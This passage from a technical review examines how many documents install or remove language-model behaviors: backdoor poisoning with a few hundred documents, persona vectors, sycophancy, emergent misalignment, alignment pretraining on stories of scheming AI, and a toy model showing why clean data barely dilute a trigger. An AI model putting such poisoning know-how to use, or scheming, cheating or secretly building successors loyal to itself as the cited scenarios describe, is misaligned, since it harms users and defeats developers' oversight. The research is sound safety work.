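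$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the weights trained without that sentence, and $N$ for the number of training sentences. The gradients $g_i$ and $q$ measure how the losses on the sentence and on the test change with small changes in the weights, and $H$ adjusts for the curvature of the training loss. A sentence scores highly if learning it moves the weights in a direction that also helps on the test, even if the sentence does not contain the construction. The researchers used an approximation that also prevents sentences with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking.

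For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 constructions, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 highest-scoring indirect sentences, meaning those that did not contain the construction, and retrained. These made up about 2.5% of the text. In every case, accuracy fell more than when they removed 60,000 similar random sentences, and the median difference was about 12 points. For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 indirect sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct ones. That comparison favors the indirect evidence, because they chose the most influential indirect sentences but sampled the direct ones at random.

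The largest drops were generally in constructions that the models had barely learned to begin with. The models had only 67 million weights, and checking the method took 270 training runs. Dai and colleagues used handwritten rules to separate direct examples of each construction from everything else, and did not check by hand how many direct examples the rules had missed.

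## Changing a disposition formed in pretraining

Li and Sreedhar could search the training text for the evidence they rewrote. To remove a disposition such as flattery or cruelty by editing documents, a developer would first have to know when the model acquires it and which documents produce it. Researchers know a fair amount about the timing but very little about the documents.

### How early traits appear

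*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four traits in 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B: evil, impoliteness, humor and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). It represented each trait by a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that separates text showing the trait from text showing its opposite.

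A model fresh from pretraining does not reliably follow instructions, so they could not simply tell it to be evil. Instead they described a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm" in one version and is harmless in another. The model then wrote what Alex would do in various situations, such as finding a neighbor's lost wallet. A second model picked out the coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of continuation:

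$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

To check that the direction affects behavior, the researchers added it to the model's activations while it answered 20 neutral prompts, much as OpenAI's researchers had done with the toxic persona feature. Activations change greatly in size during pretraining, so the researchers set the size of the added vector as a fraction of the average activation size at each checkpoint.

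Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The effect of the evil direction leveled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the humor direction barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The directions may have existed even earlier, since the method only works on models that can already write coherent text. In Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, they were present at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

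A trait that appears early may still come from many documents. Twelve billion tokens is about 7 million documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues planted. The experiment does not show whether the evil direction came from a few hundred of these documents or whether nearly all of them contributed a little.

The directions kept changing after they appeared. In OLMo-3-7B, the earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means identical directions and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. Early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training changes how strongly a model expresses a trait without erasing the direction. Apertus-8B is a partial exception, because vectors for the evil trait from before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

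A persona vector shows that a model can portray a trait, but not that it has the disposition. A model needs some representation of flattery and villainy to predict the lines of flatterers and villains in novels, whether or not it flatters anyone itself. Early pretraining may therefore supply a range of characters, and later training may determine which of them the assistant resembles.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) found signs of this in two open chat models. The models showed little sycophancy by default, but it was among the traits that steering increased most. For evil, the usual way of making a steering vector failed in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples. A vector from a fine-tuned variant still brought out the trait in the original model, although some refusals remained in its reasoning. Safety training had apparently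 suppressed the trait without erasing it. This is weaker evidence than a reactivation test, because a vector from another version of the model may add something that the original lacked.

### Whether flattery comes from pretraining

Sycophancy may come more from fine-tuning data than from web text. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how far samples of training data from each stage point along a model's sycophancy direction. In OLMo 3 7B, the average was −0.077 for pretraining text, +0.052 for supervised fine-tuning data and +0.066 for preference data (pairs of better and worse answers). Two other model families also had negative averages for pretraining text and positive ones for fine-tuning data. In all three, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning.

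These averages don't rule out pretraining as a source. Most web text is not a reply to a user, which may be enough to give it a low score. Flattering documents could also be rare but still numerous. Five trillion tokens would fill about 3 billion documents of the length used above, so if one in 10,000 were flattering, there would be about 300,000 of them. The OLMo sample contained about 4,000 pieces of pretraining text, so it would probably have included none of them.

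Different forms of sycophancy may also have different origins. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reviews two earlier findings that suggest this. OLMo-2 began to adopt answers suggested in the question within a few billion tokens of pretraining. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user merely challenges it was largely absent before post-training and present afterwards. A developer who wanted to remove both tendencies might have to change different documents for each.

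Nobody planted the flattery in fine-tuning data either, so it still counts as a disposition learned from ordinary data. But fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets and much easier for developers to search and replace. If most flattery comes from fine-tuning data, it may be easier to fix than a disposition whose sources are spread across the web.

### Tracing misalignment to web documents

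*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* looked for the web text behind the features that control emergent misalignment. The researchers studied four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose pretraining data are not public. As a substitute, they took one million web documents from an open pretraining collection, divided equally among 24 topics. They scored each document $y$ for each of 23 features by the feature's average activity over the document's tokens:

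$$Z_i(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} a_i(y_t)$$

where $a_i(y_t)$ is the activity of feature $i$ at token $t$ and $|y|$ is the number of tokens.

The highest-ranking documents included descriptions of manipulative villains, accounts of coercive control, and blog posts on politically or morally loaded topics. Some features responded to a manner of writing, such as mockery, across many topics. For some of these features, no single topic supplied more than a tenth of the top documents, so a developer could not remove such text by deleting one topic from the training data.

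Fine-tuning each model on a feature's top 1,000 documents made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. But in tests, training on such documents mostly did not cause misaligned behavior. For three of the features, the researchers selected 1,000 suitable documents, wrote a matching question for each and removed leftover web formatting. The highest misalignment rate after training on these was 4.58%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on the usual bad advice had produced rates of 17% to 35%.

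The same documents had more effect when GPT-4o-mini used each one as inspiration for an artificial question and answer. Training on 1,000 of these pairs raised the misalignment rate to as much as 10.8%, with 5% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random web documents had less effect. In Gemma 3, they produced a rate of 3.96%, compared with 10.42% for pairs inspired by the selected documents. The subject matter therefore contributes to misalignment, but so does the form of the examples. The researchers could not tell whether the effect of form came from the question-and-answer structure or the phrasing of model-written text.

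A document can strongly activate a feature without having helped create it. For example, a feature that responds to cruelty will respond to cruel text that the model never trained on. Nobody knows which of the million documents were in these models' training data.

A document shapes a model through the gradient step it causes when the model trains on it. Once a model predicts villains well, one more villain story may hardly change the weights, while a duller document from early in pretraining may have changed them a lot. Documents without cruelty can also help form the feature by teaching the model when the feature should stay inactive. The researchers say that a direct test would require adding or filtering such documents during pretraining, which they could not afford.

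The weak effect of the human-written documents does not rule out that such documents helped form the disposition in pretraining. Training a finished chat model on a thousand documents poorly approximates pretraining, when the model saw millions of them while first learning to represent people.

### Adding and filtering text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* describes experiments that did change the pretraining text. The researchers suspected that text about scheming and rebellious machines teaches models to expect bad behavior from AI. They wrote 4,174 questions that place an AI in a difficult situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI itself. They based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

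For each article question, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI behaves well in a similar situation, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents were written as news reports, research papers, lectures and stories. None covered the textbook questions, so those could be used to test whether the effect generalizes.

The unmodified model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. For a filtered model, the researchers replaced every document flagged by a list of forbidden terms, 9.30% of the web text and 7.88% of the midtraining text. Other models were trained on all the ordinary text plus the artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results after every model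 received the same post-training.

| Change to the training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Documents about aligned AI added only at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

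These changes involved far more than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted. The researchers generated 14.9 million artificial documents, of which about 7.5 million describe aligned behavior, or 30,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues used. The version with documents added only at the end, during an extra billion tokens of training, used about 500 million tokens of them, or roughly 680,000 documents of average length. The filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens of web text, equivalent to about 28 million documents as long as the poisoned ones.

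None of these figures is a minimum. The models usually reached their final misalignment rates fairly early in midtraining, so less text might have been enough. But the researchers tested the models only once every 8.4 billion tokens, an interval that contained more than 100,000 artificial documents, so their results can't show what a few hundred would do. The researchers list as an open question whether a fixed amount of text is enough.

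The content mattered as well as the amount. In another experiment, the researchers used 5,219 long works of fiction with a friendly AI added, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These came to 881 million tokens, more than the 500 million that had worked well at the end of training, but they did little to reduce misalignment. The researchers suggest this was because most of the text is plot and scenery, and the low-stakes situations are too unlike the test questions.

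It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from removing a disposition rather than adding one. Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. The unmodified model chose it 45% of the time, so the added documents may have taught a preference where the model mostly had none. But an average near 50% can also result from firm preferences that differ between questions, so the scores alone can't show whether the model lacked a preference. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary web text had taught some misalignment, because it chose the misaligned action less often without training on any documents about aligned AI.

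The researchers changed a fairly specific disposition, which is how a model expects an AI to act when the stakes are high. This is much broader than a backdoor but narrower than a general manner such as politeness. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the change carried over to situations the documents did not cover, but the models' scores on tests of general personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, barely moved. The researchers ran each condition only once, because a training run costs about $35,000.

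Adding documents worked much better than deleting them. The filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 31% of cases, although the filter was deliberately broad. The researchers designed it to catch all 230 documents about hostile machines in a hand-labeled sample, and it also removed harmless articles that mentioned machine learning. A more precise filter might achieve the same reduction with far fewer deletions. Combining filtering with added aligned documents lowered the rate to 4.2%, but most of the extra benefit from filtering disappeared after post-training.

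Filtering seems to be more effective against technical knowledge than against dispositions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data gives open models safeguards that resist tampering. A specialized procedure is probably harder to infer from the remaining text than flattery or a tendency to lie.

### What survives later training

Post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* used more than 2 million conversations, followed by roughly 260,000 preference pairs. It narrowed the differences between the models, but the one trained with documents about aligned AI kept a large advantage over the unmodified one. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9.3% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the unmodified model.

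Puzzlingly, when the researchers spread documents about misaligned AI throughout training, the model was less misaligned after post-training than the unmodified one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added such documents only at the very end, the misalignment rate was 73.5% before post-training and 45.7% afterwards, well above the unmodified model's. Whether the documents reduced or increased misalignment apparently depended on their timing, but these were single runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

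This was an easy test of whether the disposition survives post-training. The safety examples in post-training mainly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test questions were about deception and seeking power. Post-training therefore did little to reinforce or oppose the disposition directly. It also did not include reinforcement learning, which developers of leading models use heavily.

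The effect lasted through further training on 1.86 million conversations about programming and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates stayed close to where post-training had left them, whereas the theory of elasticity predicts a return to pretraining levels. The models trained on aligned documents already had low rates after pretraining, so the unmodified model is more informative. It also showed no general drift back toward its higher pretraining rate.

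The added documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four main models gave broadly harmful answers, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. A small set of harmful examples can therefore change a disposition that survives training on millions of harmless ones.

### Deleting the most influential examples

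No known study has removed a broad disposition formed in pretraining by deleting a small set of ordinary documents. The closest results come from later stages of training, where the datasets are small enough to delete examples and retrain repeatedly.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a fault in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. The model refused harmful requests but complied about 7% of the time when the request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It learned this from its preference data, in which some pairs marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal.

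To find the pairs responsible, they computed a vector $v_b$ for the fault, which is the average difference in activations between the harmful answers and the earlier refusals. For each preference pair $d$, they computed a similar vector $v_d$ from the preferred answer and the rejected one, and ranked the pairs by

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b \rVert\,\lVert v_d \rVert}$$

A high score means the pair pushes the model toward the fault. This ranking also relies on activations, but Xiao and Aranguri tested it by retraining. Deleting the 30,000 highest-ranking pairs out of 378,341 reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%. Keeping those pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced the rate to 1.7%, so examples that contradicted the fault again worked better than deletion.

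This is the best counterexample to the idea that faults learned from ordinary data are too diffuse to trace. It is limited as evidence about dispositions, however, because the fault appeared only with a formatting instruction, which makes it more like an accidental backdoor than a general tendency. The deleted set was also 120 times as large as a set of 250 documents, and deleting it did not remove the fault completely. *Concept Influence* (2026) similarly reports that small subsets of the data have a disproportionate effect on unwanted behavior, and that removing them changes the behavior predictably. Its experiments used emergent misalignment and a real post-training dataset, so they do not cover pretraining either.

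Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that deletion can fail even when researchers correctly identify the most influential examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which gave it a misalignment rate of about 45%. They estimated each example's influence, deleted some and retrained, with 12 runs for each set. Deleting a random 20% made almost no difference. Deleting the most influential 20%, or 1,180 examples, lowered the rate only to about 40%. Deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

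Training on 5% of the bad-advice examples, or 295, produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set, even when the researchers chose the examples at random. A developer who deleted a random 95% of the bad advice would therefore still get a misaligned model. Almost any few hundred examples from this dataset can install the disposition, so no particular few hundred are essential.

All 5,900 examples were deliberately bad advice on one subject, so they may be more interchangeable than ordinary web documents. But if many different web documents can each produce the same disposition in a model, deleting the few hundred most influential ones would leave plenty of others that produce it.

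## Why some changes need few documents and others many

The number of examples that changed a behavior ranged from about a hundred to several hundred thousand. The table lists the seven cases, with separate rows for the two faults that He and colleagues planted.

| Behavior | Examples that taught it | Examples used to remove or suppress it | Was the target known? | Did the removal last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
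| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 (100 failed) | Not tested | Not applicable | Not tested |
| German after a trigger (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 90 or 180 | 100 cut attack success below 30% | The behavior, but not the trigger | Not tested |
| Broad misalignment (GPT-4o) | 6,000 | About 140 | The behavior, which has no trigger | Not tested |
| Cheating when given a hint (GPT-OSS-20B) | 2,000 | 1,000 | Yes, including the hint | Partly: 5.9% rose to 11.1% after unrelated training |
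| Broad misalignment (GPT-OSS-20B) | 6,000 | 500 | The behavior, which has no trigger | Yes, under unrelated training |
| Capitals that the training data mention often (OLMo-7B) | Median of 1.7 million nearby mentions | Questions about up to 100 facts | Yes | Incomplete from the start |
| "An" before a vowel sound (tiny models) | About 486,000 | About 437,000 rewritten, which left 13% accuracy | Yes | Not tested |
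| Choosing misaligned actions as an AI (pretraining) | Unknown | About 680,000 added at the end; fewer not tested | Broadly | Partly: 0.9% rose to 15.2% after post-training |

No row gives both the minimum number of examples needed to teach a behavior and the minimum needed to remove it. Still, every successful change with 1,000 examples or fewer involved something researchers had recently added to a model. These additions included both broad and narrow faults, so a behavior's breadth can't fully explain how many examples a change needs.

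### Why clean data barely dilute a trigger

A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows how a few documents can be enough. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Let $t$ be 1 when the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The probability of the behavior is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a + b\,t)}}$$

Here $a$ sets how common the behavior is in general, and $b$ sets how much the trigger adds. Both start at 0, and each document supplies one gradient step of size $\eta$. A document that does not show the behavior changes them to

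$$a - \eta\,p \qquad \text{and} \qquad b - \eta\,p\,t$$

A clean document has $t = 0$, so it lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. As the behavior becomes rare, $p$ approaches $e^{a}$ and each further document moves $a$ less. If $n$ is the number of clean documents, then $da/dn \approx -\eta e^{a}$, which gives $a \approx -\log(\eta n)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a million clean documents bring $a$ to about −11.5, and 20 million bring it to about −14.5.

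A poisoned document contains the trigger and shows the behavior, so it raises $b$ by $\eta(1-p)$, which is close to $\eta$ while the behavior is still unlikely. For the trigger to produce the behavior half the time, $b$ must cancel $a$. This takes about

$$\frac{\log(\eta n)}{\eta}$$

poisoned documents, or 115 for a million clean documents and 145 for 20 million. Twenty times as much clean data therefore requires only 26% more poison. The estimate leaves out two smaller effects that pull in opposite directions. Poisoned documents also raise $a$ until later clean ones push it back down, and each raises $b$ less once the behavior becomes likely.

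These figures are close to the number of poisoned documents after which the gibberish backdoor appeared, but only because of the choice of $\eta$. Halving $\eta$ would nearly double them. The useful result is the logarithm, which arises because clean data provide no evidence about what should come after the trigger.

Real models depend on clean data even less than this. In the formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results, the required number of poisons grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. In their formula for pretraining Pythia, $n$ doesn't appear at all:

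$$\text{ASR}(\beta) = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ counts fully poisoned batches, as seems likely from the numbers, the attack success rate is 14% after one such batch, 48% after two and 90% after four.

The toy model does worse on fine-tuning. It predicts that going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples doubles the number of poisoned examples required, from 46 to 92. Backdooring GPT-3.5-turbo took between 50 and 90 at every dataset size tested. The comparison is fair in one respect, because Souly and colleagues used a batch size of one for the German backdoor, so each example had its own gradient step, as in the toy model.

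The model's starting point probably explains the difference. Before fine-tuning, a chat model almost never answers an English question in German. If $a$ starts at −10 instead of 0, it becomes $-\log(e^{10} + \eta n)$ after $n$ clean examples. The required poison then rises only from 100 to 104, because the fine-tuning data add little to what the model has already learned.

The toy model also exaggerates the effect of the learning rate. With 1,000 clean examples, lowering $\eta$ from 0.16 to 0.01 raises the required poison about sevenfold in the toy model, but the same sixteenfold reduction raised it 4.5-fold in GPT-3.5-turbo. It is also wrong about the order of the data. It predicts that a block of poison at the end of training needs only about half as many documents, since no clean data follow to push $a$ back down. In Llama, however, scattered poison worked better than a block at the end.

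It does explain why a backdoor can leak. Without clean data, $a$ and $b$ rise together, so by the time the trigger produces the behavior 99% of the time, the behavior also appears on 91% of inputs without the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues saw something similar in the agents trained on the fewest benign conversations.

The toy model assumes that the network can already recognize the trigger, which may be why it can't account for the 750 or more examples those agents needed to learn a date. It also can't reproduce Clarke and colleagues' finding that added clean data can make a backdoor appear where there was none.

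### What it takes to remove the trigger

Counterexamples that contain the trigger have $t = 1$, so they lower both $a$ and $b$. Suppose the trigger works 90% of the time. At $\eta = 0.1$, reducing this to 30% takes about 26 counterexamples, reducing it to 5% takes about 120, and reducing it to 1% takes about 530. The first two figures are similar to the number of documents needed for installation. The last few percentage points take many more because each counterexample changes $a$ and $b$ only slightly once the model usually responds correctly.

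Clean documents without the trigger remove the backdoor only by lowering $a$ further. If a million of them came before the poison, roughly another 20 million are needed to go from 90% to 30%. This fits the slow, roughly logarithmic decline in Pythia, but not the result in Llama, where 100,000 harmless instructions brought attack success close to zero. Clean training in a real network can change the weights behind a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in the training data.

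The toy model also poorly fits the result from the hundred German questions with English answers. These examples did not contain the trigger, so they should not have affected $b$. But a chat model normally answers a German question in German, so each example would have produced a large error and a large correction. If the backdoor relied on the same weights as writing German, the correction would have weakened it too, but the toy model has no such shared weights.

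### The balance of evidence

A behavior without a trigger depends on $a$ alone, and ordinary training data usually contain evidence for and against it. If $S$ documents show the behavior and $C$ show the alternative, the loss is lowest when

$$p = \frac{S}{S + C}, \qquad a = \log\frac{S}{C}$$

If 1,000,000 documents show the behavior and 250,000 show the alternative, the rate is 80%. Mixing in 250 counterexamples lowers it to 79.98%. Reaching 20% would take 3.75 million additional counterexamples, or the deletion of 937,500 documents that show the behavior. Rewriting documents is more efficient, because each rewrite removes an example of the behavior and adds a counterexample, but it would still take 750,000 rewrites.

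The same rule applies to a backdoor if we count only the documents that contain the trigger. The attacker wrote all 250 of them, so none counteract the backdoor.

Li and Sreedhar's edits to the pronoun rule provide a numerical test of whether the models simply matched the evidence. If they did, the margin between "she" and "he" would equal the logarithm of the ratio of supporting to competing cases.

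| Share of "she" changed to "he" | Ratio of support to competing evidence | Margin predicted from the ratio | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.91 | +2.07 | +3.68 |
| 43.7% | 1.04 | +0.04 | +0.27 |
| 64.5% (voided) | 0.49 | −0.71 | −0.38 |
| 100% | 0.02 | −3.9 | −2.99 |

The prediction matches the measured order and change of sign, though the measured margin is always somewhat more favorable to "she" than predicted. The amount of text mattered less than the ratio. Li and Sreedhar trained on two text collections, stories and web text, with three limits on the amount of distinct text in each. The rule survived at all three limits on the stories and at none on web text.

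The account works less well on the web text itself. The count that Li and Sreedhar chose in advance gave a ratio of 6.94 for the pronoun rule, which should have been enough for the rule to survive, but that count missed every girl's name in the web text. A simpler count of neighboring words gave a ratio of 0.46, which predicts a margin of −0.78. The measured margin was −0.52. This agreement is weak evidence, because Li and Sreedhar turned to the simpler count after the original one failed.

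The failed restoration is a bigger problem for the balance-of-evidence explanation. Support for the added names far outweighed the competing evidence, yet the rule did not return for the tested names. The explanation can account for this only if each name, or small group of names, has a partly separate balance, and it doesn't predict how much evidence about one name should count for another.

### Mixing examples in and training on them last

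The 3.75 million figure applies when the counterexamples are part of one large mixture. Developers more often take a finished model and train it on counterexamples alone. In the toy model, lowering the rate from 80% to 20% this way takes about 65 counterexamples in a row with $\eta = 0.1$ and about 6,500 with $\eta = 0.001$. The counterexamples don't have to outnumber the earlier documents, because the model is no longer being trained on those.

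This explains GPT-4o's re-alignment much better than counting examples does, since about 140 good examples would hardly have mattered among 6,000 bad ones. It also explains how 6,000 pieces of insecure code could override the far larger amount of text from which GPT-4o had learned to behave well.

A change made this way is also easy to undo if training on the old data resumes. After the 65 counterexamples, about 80 documents from the original mixture would bring the rate back up to 70%. But later training usually uses other data, which may have little to do with the behavior. The documents that *Alignment Pretraining* added at the very end lost only part of their effect in post-training. The toy model doesn't include the general pull back toward pretraining behavior that Ji and colleagues propose.

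The learning rate sets how much influence late examples have. A falling rate would explain why Li and Sreedhar's late documents had little effect, and why the final block of poison failed in one of the Llama experiments.

The toy model's prediction for facts seems to be untested. With $\eta = 0.1$ and no competing evidence, 4,897 mentions of a capital (the median for the rarer group) would raise its score to about 6.2, and 1.7 million mentions would raise it to about 12.1. Making the model wrong half the time would then take about 72 counterexamples for the rarer capital and 131 for the more common one. The common one is harder to unlearn, which matches what Krishnan and colleagues found, but 357 times as many mentions require less than twice as many counterexamples. Making a model wrong half the time is a much weaker standard than erasing the fact.

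A single score for each behavior can't represent a hidden trace of earlier training. Huang and colleagues found that models with similar scores relearned a behavior at different speeds, whereas a single score would predict similar speeds. A single score also can't explain why the repaired models in He and colleagues' study ended up less misaligned than an untouched model after training on the same insecure code.

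### When one example stands for many

Suppose flattery takes 1,000 forms, such as praising poems and agreeing with mistakes about taxes, and the rate of each form depends on a separate number. Reducing every rate from 80% to 20% at $\eta = 0.1$ would take 65 counterexamples per form, or 65,000 in all. If all the forms depend on one shared number, 65 are enough. The number of documents a change needs can therefore depend more on how the model generalizes than on how many situations the behavior covers.

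Emergent misalignment seems close to the shared case. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that strengthening a single feature could produce misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies the relevant persona structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Because the structure is already there, it is a more plausible cause than a pattern that researchers find only after a model has become misaligned.

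Wang and colleagues found further evidence by training OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using an automated grader that rewarded bad code or inaccurate advice. A reward is one number for a whole answer, so it gives the model less information than a worked example, which specifies every word. Training on rewards still produced broad misalignment, more strongly in a version of the model without safety training. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. In some of its written reasoning, the model described taking on a "bad boy" persona.

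The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Similarly, the toy model's score can rise a lot before its output visibly changes. Raising that score from −8 to −5 increases the probability of the behavior only from 0.03% to 0.7%.

But examples don't always generalize this well. Examples with new names did not restore the pronoun rule for the tested names, and everyday instructions containing the trigger did not remove Kim and colleagues' code backdoors. Wang and colleagues say their result does not imply that light fine-tuning can correct every kind of misalignment. A developer would have to test whether different forms of flattery change together before assuming that a few frank answers will reduce flattery in general.

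### Other possible explanations

Removing a behavior may look harder than installing it because the person removing it often knows less than the attacker. This matters a lot for backdoors, where about a hundred counterexamples aimed at the behavior did more to remove it than thousands of ordinary documents. It matters even more for deletion, since a developer can't delete documents without first finding them.

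However, removal can require many edits even when the target is known. Li and Sreedhar knew exactly which words supported their rules and still had to rewrite hundreds of thousands of them. Removal can also take relatively few examples when the target is vague. He and colleagues suppressed most of the broad misalignment with 500 general safety answers, although they had no specific cue to target.

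Part of the apparent difference also arises because removal is held to a stricter test. He et al. require a good suppression method to stop the behavior, keep it from returning and preserve the model's general ability. Their own installation of cheating would fail the last requirement, because it lowered accuracy on questions without hints from 57.5% to 45.5% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 53.8% to 46.8% in Qwen3-4B. Supervised removal brought GPT-OSS-20B back to 57.2%, but Qwen3-4B only to 47.4%.

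Some installations avoid this kind of damage. Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on every standard test they compared. A poisoned Llama model fell from 95% to 75% on an easy science exam, but a copy fine-tuned without poison fell further, to 50%, so the poison does not seem to be the cause. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on data without multiple-choice questions made both models worse at answering with a single letter.

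The tests also had different thresholds. Installing gibberish counted as successful if perplexity rose by 50, while removing a fact can count as a failure if the model still recognizes the fact when shown the answer. Different thresholds can't explain the grammar results, though. Li and Sreedhar used the same prompts to measure whether a rule had formed and whether it had disappeared, and removal still required changing most of the evidence.

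Behaviors learned from many documents may also be hard to remove because the network stores them in several places. This would explain why Krishnan and colleagues' larger models could complete more of the biographies after they had stopped answering questions about them. It is also consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that hard-to-unlearn facts depend on a wider range of connections, and with Ustaomeroglu and Qu's finding that misalignment returned through new features when they blocked the known ones.

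But hundreds of thousands of supporting cases don't necessarily produce hundreds of copies. In the models that kept the pronoun rule, Li and Sreedhar attribute 75% to 90% of the margin to a single attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another. Disabling it removed the margin. This is weak evidence about larger models, since theirs had only four layers with two heads each, which left little room for redundancy. It does show that removing a behavior can take a great deal of rewritten data even when the behavior depends mostly on one component. Their removal experiments also trained new models from scratch, so there were no old copies to overcome.

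An established disposition is not always hard to remove. Small interventions can undo a model's tendency to refuse requests, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* that restoring it takes broader ones.
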